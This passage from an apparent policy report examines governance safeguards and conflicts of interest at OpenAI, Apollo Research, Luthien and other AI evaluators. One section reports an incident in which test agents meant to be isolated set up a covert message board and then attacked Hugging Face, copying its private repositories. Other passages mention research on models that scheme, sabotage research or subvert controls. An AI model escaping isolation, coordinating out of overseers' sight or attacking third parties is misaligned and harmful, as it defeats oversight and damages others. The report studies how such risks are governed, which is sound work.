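The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

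This is better than a power that nobody has ever used. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A delay could be a two-day wait for a missing document or a two-month wait for a safer model.

A serious incident that summer raised doubts about how much the committee knew. While OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and copied several of its private code repositories. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own reports and press coverage, the company had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

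- Agents began using an improvised message board on 12 May. A team noticed it that month but did not understand its significance.
- On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed it, about a week after it happened.

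The committee's power to halt a release was little use here because the agents did the damage before any release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could perhaps have required stricter isolation if it had known about the earlier warnings, but nobody has said publicly whether it knew about them. Kolter has a right to the information the company's board receives, but executives cannot pass on a danger they have not recognised. The committee is overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the incident.

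A committee of part-time directors needs staff who can look for problems themselves. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to staff for its mission at no charge, but the nonprofit does not appear to have used this right to build a team for the committee.

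OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was also out of date. It sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, but it dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to update the framework and add safeguards. It had also paused some training and testing of Astra, a model then in development, as Astra approached the framework's highest risk level for hacking. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pause suggests the framework had some effect, but OpenAI was writing the safeguards for that level after a model had reached it.

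### The cases for and against the agreement

In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. The ratings are useful because the campaign is a determined critic of OpenAI and had a strong motive to report any breach.

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | 21 days' notice; training for shared directors |
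| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| Partly compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees and conflict of interest policies |
| Too early to judge | 2 | The second nonprofit-only director; the annual public report |

The critics did not say that any commitment was definitely broken. They found two too early to judge, and Christiano's appointment has since met one of those. But they had to presume compliance on eight commitments because little evidence was public. The annual report on progress towards the mission could fill some of these gaps, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the first one, which was due around the end of October 2026.

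The rating on independent directors depends heavily on how independence is defined. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so nearly all the others are independent by a narrow test. Yet David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Under the memorandum, an independent director must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's own board decides which relationships could do so. An institution that copies this clause should give that decision to someone outside the company.

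Critics disagree about whether OpenAI's mission has changed. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dropping "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, while *Not For Private Gain* lists the mission as unchanged since then. They may be referring to different texts, because an organisation's public filings and charter can word its mission differently. The memorandum protects the version in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a change in wording elsewhere would not necessarily breach it.

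The attorneys general defend the agreement mainly by comparing it with what OpenAI first proposed. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year on her review and hired an independent financial adviser and outside lawyers. She said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Not For Private Gain agreed that the outcome was a substantial improvement on the first proposal, and suggested that the attorneys general might watch OpenAI more closely than before because the company's senior staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.

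The critics prefer to compare OpenAI's current structure with the one it had until 2025, in which the nonprofit managed the whole business. By that comparison, the public lost control over everything except safety decisions and the choice of directors. It also lost the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialise it. Those rights now include AGI.

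OpenAI defends the change by saying that it needs more money than a nonprofit can raise, and that the public benefits from the company's growth through the Foundation's shares. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Those shares could pay for a great deal of charitable work, but Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of receiving them could bias the safety committee towards releasing models quickly. The restructuring valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would make it worth roughly $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. Few companies could grow that much while often holding products back.

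### The Musk verdict and the planned flotation

*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, lost his lawsuit because the jury found that he had filed it too late. OpenAI therefore won without a ruling that the conversion was proper. The result also shows a weakness in relying on donors to enforce a charity's purpose, because a donor can run out of time to sue before the full effect of a change is clear.

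A state attorney general can act without having been a donor. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has demanded safety documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so its scrutiny doesn't depend on a nonprofit controlling the company.

OpenAI's next big change will probably be its IPO. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the IPO is now expected in the first half of that year, and that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI reportedly lowered both targets because investors showed less interest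 than the company expected.

The memorandum does not mention going public. The company would generally need the Foundation's approval to sell new shares with a vote on directors, and California would get 21 days' notice of any material reduction in the Class N rights. If the company left those rights alone, it could go public without triggering either clause. The safety committee's approval right comes from a separate contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this contract will survive.

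Public investors may have the opposite worry. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would still control the company, with no money invested in it and a legal duty to put its charitable mission first. Their coalition of more than 50 organisations, EyesOnOpenAI, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, to make OpenAI disclose such risks fully.

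A safety institution might welcome that separation of voting power from financial ownership. Investors can accept it too if they know about it before they buy, as UL Solutions' shareholders did. If OpenAI's prospectus describes the committee's powers vaguely, shareholders will have better grounds to complain the first time the committee stops a profitable release.

### Apollo Research's mission seats

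Apollo Research has no parent charity to appoint its directors. When it became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, it designated the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". The directors in those seats must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a special mandate to put the mission first. The board had only three seats at the time, so it had one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress.

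This arrangement avoids the overlapping boards at OpenAI, because Kokotajlo sits on the board that runs the business and owes no separate duties to a parent organization. He can object to a plan while it is still a draft. The mandate also protects him from complaints that he should have cared more about profit.

The independent mission director's power depends on who can replace him, which Apollo did not explain in its announcement. In an ordinary company, shareholders with a majority of the votes can elect and remove directors. If that rule applies to Apollo's mission seats, its founders and investors could replace a mission director who kept opposing them. The replacement would also have to be independent, but they could look for someone more agreeable. Apollo said it was working on further governance measures, so it may have since closed this gap.

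A mission director also cannot block a proposal alone if the board decides by simple majority. The table shows how many other directors would have to vote with the mission directors to defeat it, assuming that everyone votes and a tie counts as a defeat.

| Seats on the board | Mission directors | Votes needed to block | Other directors who must join them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 2 |
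| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 of 4 |

The mission director would be weakest on a board of five. Apollo could easily reach that size, because investors in later rounds often ask for a seat. If the fourth and fifth seats went to investors and the board then stopped growing, Apollo would never have to fill the second mission seat. It could avoid this by promising that mission directors will make up at least a third of a board of any size, which would require two on a board of four or five.

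A director without a veto still has some influence. He sees the board's papers and can have his objections recorded in the minutes. If Apollo is a Delaware company, its board can act without a meeting only if every director agrees in writing, so one director can force a discussion by refusing to sign. He can also resign. Developers hire Apollo partly for its reputation, which a public resignation by a known critic of the industry could badly damage. The threat of resigning is only effective if he is free to explain why he left, so a mission director should have that freedom guaranteed in writing before joining the board.

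New investors in later funding rounds commonly negotiate a new charter, and existing shareholders approve it because they want the money. The new charter could eliminate the board seats reserved for mission directors, or keep them but move important decisions to a committee without a mission director. A buyer of the whole company could replace the entire board. The simplest protection is a clause that requires the mission directors' consent for any change to their seats or any sale of the company.

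Apollo was well placed to obtain such a clause in its first round because investors offered more money than it could accept, but that advantage may not last. Apollo also tests models for AI developers, including OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo as one of the company's first embedded assessors. A dispute over a critical report on a large customer could reach Apollo's board, where the mission director would need an ally.

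### Luthien's empty seat

Luthien, a smaller AI safety organisation, followed Apollo's example and converted from a nonprofit to a PBC. It had joined a start-up programme for early 2026 that required a for-profit structure, and it was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible.

Luthien's charter provides for a director elected by a separate "Mission Guardian Entity." Luthien compares this to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic shares and elect some of its directors. This arrangement would resolve the question Apollo left open, because investors could not choose that director. But Luthien postponed the appointment without setting a deadline, and the clause offers no protection until someone fills the seat.

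The two founders hold shares with seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders could sell most of the company and still outvote the investors, as long as they kept more than an eighth of it. Luthien calls this "mission-protective control", and it does protect the mission against investors. It doesn't protect the mission if the founders change their minds, and their own shares gain value when the company grows. Both have signed pledges to the mission, but someone else would need the power to enforce those pledges.

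A young company has reasons to wait before appointing a mission director. Good candidates are hard to recruit before there is a product, and founders who are still changing their plans may not want to fix the details. Luthien could keep that flexibility and still commit to a deadline, such as filling the seat before it accepts more than $5 million from investors.

### A test for any charter

Anyone judging an arrangement like these can ask five questions. The answers below use only information that each organisation or its regulators have made public.

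| Question | OpenAI | Apollo Research | Luthien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can say no? | The nonprofit's safety committee | A majority of the board | The founders, through their votes |
| Who can replace that person? | The nonprofit's board, most of whom also run the company | Not public for the mission seat | Nobody outside, until the guardian body exists |
| Who pays them? | Not set in the memorandum | Not public | Not public |
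| What do they get to see? | What the company's board sees | What other directors see | No mission director to see anything |
| Who can sue? | Two attorneys general, and shareholders | Shareholders, if Delaware law applies | Shareholders |

OpenAI has the strongest answers on who can say no and who can sue, but a weak one on replacement. Its first year also suggests that founders usually give the fourth question too little attention, because a committee with a clear right to stop a release could do nothing about agents whose behaviour the company itself had not understood.

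The hypothetical institute can use the same questions to draft terms for its monitoring company. It might require a safety director who can delay any release for 60 days if she gives written reasons, and extend the delay once if an outside expert agrees that the fault is serious. Her power is limited because an overcautious director with an unlimited veto could ruin the company, and few investors would accept such a veto.

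Only institute trustees with no stake in the company would appoint her, for a fixed three-year term, and they could remove her early only for misconduct or long absence. She would own no shares. Before the first investment arrives, the company would put her fees for the whole term, perhaps $180,000, into an account that the institute controls. The company would still pay for her work but could not cut her pay after a decision it disliked.

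Engineers would have to send her every report of a serious fault within two days, without asking the chief executive first. She would also have a small budget for outside tests, since staff may miss a fault or play it down. In the example at the start, she would hear that the new version misses a common attack as soon as the engineer reports it. The largest customer's threat to leave would not affect her pay or her seat.

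The institute also needs a way to enforce these terms. As a shareholder, it might be able to sue over the directors' duty to the company's purpose, but it plans to sell its shares. The licence for the tool can give it a right to sue that does not depend on owning shares. The institute could threaten to end the licence if the company overrides the safety director, but doing so would cut off every user of the tool and destroy the value of any shares the institute still held, so the company might not believe the threat. A right to ask a court to stop the release, together with a right to publish the fault, would be much less damaging for the institute to use.

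## Research and evaluation that touch the company's products

The safety director in the last example has a budget for outside tests of the monitoring tool. The institute that built the tool could run those tests faster than anyone else, but it has a stake in the result. Hospitals that invent a drug face the same choice, and their own associations advise them to let someone else run the trial.

### The presumption in medicine

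The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) published advice on researchers' financial interests in 2001 and on institutions' interests in 2002. Both reports contain a rebuttable presumption that anyone with a significant financial interest in research on people should not conduct it except in compelling circumstances. The Association of American Universities gave similar advice in 2001. In 2008 the two associations issued joint guidance that repeated the presumption and included the model policy on quarterly reports from technology transfer offices.

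Under the presumption, a hospital has to explain why it should run a trial when others could. Without it, a critic would have to show that the hospital's shares would bias the trial, which is rarely possible. The AAMC did not define "compelling", so each institution decides case by case.

McKinney and Korn (2005), in *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug*, debated whether this is too strict. Ross McKinney argued that the settlement over Jesse Gelsinger's death had created an unofficial ban on institutions testing their own inventions, and that medicine did not need one, since drug companies test their own drugs. The main difference he saw was in ethics review. A company sends its plans to an independent commercial review board, while a university that has invested in a drug uses its own board, whose members it employs. McKinney would have let the university run the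 trial if an outside board approved and oversaw it. He also wanted independent monitoring of safety data, thorough audits, and a committee to make sure researchers submitted every meaningful result for publication.

David Korn, a senior AAMC official, defended the presumption. He would let an institution with a stake take part only if it had a unique capability and others could not do the research as safely or as well without it. He thought McKinney's plan was unfeasible because outside monitors would have to be so deeply involved in the research. He also thought the plan's protections would do little for trust because the public would not see them.

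McKinney replied that inventors are more motivated than anyone else to see a technology through to widespread use. He argued that sending their trials elsewhere would make patients only slightly safer and would significantly slow new treatments. Neither man offered figures for these effects.

McKinney and Korn both rejected a flat ban and accepted safeguards, but they disagreed about the default. Korn's version protects trust better because outsiders can easily see that another hospital ran the trial. Its weakness is the exception, because each institution judges whether its own capability is unique, and the people who know enough to judge may well work with the inventor.

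Parks and Disis (2004), in *Conflicts of interest in translational research*, make a stronger case for the inventor. They call prohibitions "blunt tools" and would use them only as a last resort. A ban on financial interests can leave other biasing interests in place, and it can separate the scientist who understands a treatment from the doctor who tests it. They suggest this separation may explain why many new agents show no activity in the first phase of human trials. This is plausible, but they give no data for it. Disis also worked in a tumour vaccine group whose research such bans would restrict.

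Even so, Parks and Disis accept that prohibition may be the only answer for some start-ups. An established drug company can survive one failed trial, but a start-up may depend on a single project. The hypothetical monitoring company has one product, so one bad report could ruin it.

The inventor's knowledge is a weaker reason to let an institute evaluate its own product when the product is software than when it is a new biological treatment. An outside team can install the monitoring tool, read its manual and start attacking it within days. By default, therefore, the institute should not publish evaluations of the tool. An exception might be justified if a test needed dangerous attack methods that the institute could not safely share.

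### What a management plan prevents

An institution that does get an exception needs a management plan. The table lists six common conditions.

| Condition | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| An outside lead investigator | The inventor decides whom to enrol and when to stop | The inventor may still design the study, as James Wilson did at Penn |
| Analysis by people without a stake | Someone with shares makes doubtful choices about the data | A design that favoured the product from the start |
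| A plan registered in advance | Researchers change the main measure after seeing the results | A weak comparison that was in the plan all along |
| A right to publish | The company buries a bad result | Researchers who decide not to write it up |
| Disclosure in each paper | Readers mistake the authors for outsiders | The bias itself, which readers cannot measure |
| Outside ethics review | Employees judge a project their employer has invested in | Faults that appear only after approval |

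Registration would be especially useful in AI testing because evaluators can count failures in many ways. Suppose the institute tests the monitoring tool against five types of attack, with 100 attacks of each type. The tool catches 90 percent of the attacks in four types and 50 percent in the fifth, or 82 percent overall. If the testers decide afterwards that the fifth type is unrealistic and drop it, the figure rises to 90 percent. They may have a good reason, but readers can judge it only if the testers published the list of attacks beforehand. If publishing the list would help attackers, the institute could deposit it with an outside reviewer instead.

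The right to publish depends on the terms of the contract. Parks and Disis would give a sponsor a short period to look for confidential information, but never control over publication. An AI evaluator may also have to give a developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing. A fixed limit, such as 30 days, keeps that period from becoming a veto.

Outside ethics review works differently in AI because most tests involve no patients. The nearest equivalent is a reviewer who decides whether a test is too dangerous to run and whether its results are safe to publish. That reviewer should come from outside the institute, since staff who own shares in the company could cite security to withhold an embarrassing result. McKinney admitted that commercial review boards also have to please their customers, so the institute should not be able to replace a reviewer over a decision it disliked.

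These conditions work only while enough people at the institute have no stake in the company. Founders often want to give shares to colleagues who helped them. Parks and Disis warn that the institution must then remove those colleagues from the work it hired them to do. They describe a tipping point at which so many people have an interest that nobody can manage the conflict. If eight of the hypothetical institute's ten most experienced testers accept shares, moving their work to the other two would overload them and leave nobody to check it.

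### Four conflicts for an AI evaluator

A drug trial usually concerns one product, but an AI evaluator that has created a company can have several conflicts of interest at once, and these can bias its judgement in different directions.

| Conflict | Example at the hypothetical institute | Likely bias | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing its own product | It measures how many attacks its monitoring tool catches | Too lenient | An outside team runs the test and publishes the result |
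| Testing a customer | It evaluates a model from a developer that buys the tool | Too lenient | It sells a developer evaluations or software, but not both |
| Testing a competitor | It reports on a rival monitoring tool | Too harsh | It leaves rival tools to other evaluators |
| Setting a standard | It recommends what every monitoring tool should detect | Towards what its own tool already does | People with no stake in any such tool make the final decision |

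The company should test its own tool constantly, as any software maker would. The conflict arises when the institute publishes the results as an independent evaluation. The company can publish them under its own name instead, so that readers will take its commercial interest into account.

Many developers build their own monitoring systems, so a developer can be both a customer and a competitor. The institute then has a reason to evaluate the developer's system harshly, because it wants to sell its own tool, and a reason to evaluate it leniently, because it wants the next testing contract. It cannot assume that these interests cancel out, since nobody can measure them and one may be much stronger.

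### Apollo Research's evaluations and product

Apollo Research evaluates AI models for the companies that build them and also offers Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents described in its *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. When Apollo became a public benefit corporation, it said it would prioritize product customers at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. It also planned to keep evaluating models for frontier developers, so the same company could easily be a Watcher customer and have its models evaluated by Apollo.

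Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives four rules, which it published two months before announcing the change:

- It does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It does not take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, outside the evaluation contracts.
- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation.
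- It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for evaluations. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that its field should develop like larger, well-established industries. Charging a market price also guards against inflated fees, which could serve as disguised gifts.

The first rule removes the crudest incentive, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire someone else next time. The second rule stops a developer from buying part of Apollo but does not cover sales of Watcher, because a software subscription is neither a grant nor an investment. The third rule would apply to an employee who owns OpenAI shares but not to one who owns Apollo shares and would gain if OpenAI bought Watcher. These gaps may exist simply because Apollo wrote the rules before it had a product to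 sell. Apollo could close most of them by publishing which of the developers it evaluates also buy its software, and roughly how much of its income they provide.

Apollo has a separate product team, so its evaluators are less likely to also have sales targets. However, the separation does not extend to its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists him under leadership and also under monitoring and product. Apollo could strengthen the separation by letting its head of research approve evaluation reports without him, and by letting the independent mission director decide any dispute between them.

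Apollo has published findings that developers would probably not have chosen. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than previous models, and that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that only wanted to please developers would have avoided both. But a few unwelcome findings cannot show that an evaluator is impartial on average, just as 20 favourable reports could not show that it was biased.

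### The OpenAI pilot

In November 2026 Apollo Research and three other organisations agreed to work inside OpenAI as embedded assessors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff would spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. They would examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

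The last of these subjects is close to Apollo's own business. If Apollo found that OpenAI could not detect dangerous reasoning, the finding might help to sell monitoring tools, including Watcher. No public evidence suggests that this has influenced Apollo's work. Few organisations have the skills to do the assessment, which might count as a compelling circumstance by Korn's standard. It would also be a reason to have someone who sells no monitoring tools check that part of the report.

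Apollo and OpenAI have worked together, including on training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. This gives Apollo useful knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models, but Apollo may also be judging methods it helped to study. It would have an intellectual interest in those methods even if OpenAI paid it nothing.

Evaluators' right to publish appears to have improved over the past year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and test results on unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that several testers had published their reports. It also said payment never depends on results,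 but a company that has to approve a report can still delay or stop it.

The terms of the pilot are better, judging by Apollo's own summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions.

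That right to explain matters because redactions can be extensive. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Anthropic's use of AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers. Readers could at least see that METR had relied on evidence they could not check.

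A stricter rule covers what OpenAI's employees tell Apollo. Apollo cannot publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an engineer's warning might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified claim.

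NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This rule may well deter an employee with a serious concern. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. It added that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

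The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, publicly accused OpenAI of reducing the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

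Apollo's complaint is some evidence of independence, because it risked Apollo's relationship with an important developer. Apollo also had a commercial reason to speak up, since a weak report on OpenAI would damage the reputation that other customers pay for. In this case, speaking up served both its business and the public interest. That might not be true if the disagreement were about something outsiders would never notice.

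### Evaluators who refuse payment

Another of the four assessors, the nonprofit Transluce, is not accepting money from OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will provide only computing, equipment and temporary workspace for the six-week project. METR has also declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator that takes no fee has less reason to worry about losing a customer.

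Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. It can request more during the project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer could misuse this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those may be the most capable ones it sees.

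Transluce obtained two protections that an institute could copy. It will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so refusing exposes OpenAI to public criticism. It will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit and can complain to it directly. The committee would have a source of warnings other than OpenAI's executives.

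Donors pay for much of this work, and they have interests too. A foundation that wants stricter AI laws, for example, may prefer alarming results. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pool money in a common assessment fund. An evaluator could then criticise one developer without losing that developer's fee. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund. If the companies also chose the evaluators, an evaluator that offended one developer might lose its income from all of them. People from outside the industry should choose who receives the money.

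The fourth assessor, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. It will use its own platform in the assessment, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator whose client might buy it has far more at stake than a fee, so the published report should disclose any such talks. OpenAI could add that requirement to its protocols for the pilots, which cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

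### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI was late to disclose who had funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it released in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when earlier models had solved under 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the project, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding.

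OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. In January 2025 Epoch said that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them for independent testing. Besiroglu, the co-founder who later left to start Mechanize, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

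Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public, and it solved about 10 percent of the problems. The released model differed from the one in the December announcement, and OpenAI had used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated. But people who already distrusted the arrangement had little reason to accept an innocent explanation.

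OpenAI was Epoch's customer, owned the test, and was also its subject. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part and let readers treat the first score more cautiously, but it would not have kept the solutions from OpenAI. Withholding the 50 solutions addresses that problem directly, and Epoch could have insisted on this before it signed the contract. A safety institute should refuse any contract that stops it from naming its funder, since security seldom requires keeping the name secret.

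### Arena and the "Leaderboard Illusion"

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns millions of these votes into a ranking that developers often cite in advertising. The project became a company in 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led its $100 million seed round. It later began to sell evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

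In April 2025 Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique reporting that some developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, which they could use to tune their models to the site.

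Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but random variation in the votes typically moves each score by about 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of any gain would be genuine. New votes after release should remove much of the luck, but the first ranking usually gets the most publicity.

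Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and understated the share of open models on the site. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. In Arena's view, a developer that submitted more versions than its rivals had not treated them unfairly. This is a fair answer to the charge of secret favours. It is less convincing as a defence of the ranking's accuracy, because a small developer with one model cannot use a right to test 27. Arena had also changed its policy earlier that month, after it emerged that the version of Llama 4 that ranked highly was not the one Meta had released.

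Several of the critics also had a conflict of interest, since they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in Arena's ranking. Their figures deserve checking for that reason. Their method is published, so outsiders can check it much more easily than they can judge the critics' motives.

Much of this dispute concerns practices that began before Arena was a company, so its investors did not cause them. But Arena now has more at stake, because it earns money from developers that want to rank highly and its ranking makes its other services valuable. It could reduce suspicion by publishing, beside each score, how many private versions the developer tested and whether the developer pays Arena.

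### Setting the standard and selling help to meet it

Evaluators help write the rules of their field because they know it well. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators test specific safety claims and report publicly, and many of its principles come from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Jotautaitė's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), also from Apollo, proposes claims for judging developers' monitoring systems, and Apollo offers a monitoring tool itself. Such proposals are useful, and anyone can criticise them. The conflict would become serious if a regulator adopted a seller's criteria without consulting its competitors and people with nothing to sell.

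US hospital accreditation has involved a similar conflict for decades. The Joint Commission inspects and accredits most US hospitals, and a hospital can use accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The Joint Commission also controls an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, that sells advice on how to meet the standards. A hospital might reasonably wonder whether buying the advice would help it pass the inspection.

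The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the relationship in December 2006. The two organisations had set up a firewall in 1987 to stop them from sharing information about particular hospitals. For example, the consultants were not supposed to tell the accreditor which hospitals were their clients. Both had taken steps to strengthen the firewall since 2003, including monitoring staff compliance more closely. The GAO called the accreditor's independence vitally important and said it would be prudent for both to keep assessing the firewall.

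A firewall like this stops inspectors from favouring clients, because they do not know who the clients are, but the organisation's leaders still know that the affiliate earns money from hospitals that find the standards difficult. They could gain from stricter or more complicated standards even if every inspection were fair. For the same reason, the hypothetical institute should let people outside both the institute and the company decide what a good monitoring tool must detect.

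A small institute would also find the firewall hard to copy, because its testers would soon guess which developers had bought the tool. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare proposed a rule that depends less on secrecy. It would bar accreditors and their consulting arms from selling advice to a healthcare provider before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a later one, or in response to a complaint.

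A time limit is easier to check than a firewall, because an outsider needs only the dates of the sale and the inspection. For an AI evaluator, a 12-month gap would amount to a complete ban, since developers release new models every few months and would always be due for another test. The institute would have to treat each developer as either a software customer or a subject of evaluation. It would lose some income, but it could choose which of the two sources of revenue it wants from each developer.

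Governments are starting to decide who counts as an independent evaluator of AI. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models should have. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An institute that wants such work should check how these rules treat software sales, shared owners and recent consulting before it signs a licence with its own company. A contract that brings in $400,000 a year could disqualify it from audits worth much more.

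## Checking and enforcing the arrangements

Suppose the hypothetical institute has promised to sell two thirds of its shares once they exceed the trustees' limit. The price rises quickly, and the trustees decide to hold out for more. They have broken their own policy, but probably nobody outside the institute can make them sell unless they put the promise in a contract. US law gives outsiders some power over how a charity handles its money, but much less over whether it stays impartial.

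### Who can enforce what

| Who can act | What they can do | Power over a privately funded AI safety nonprofit | Power once a company does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
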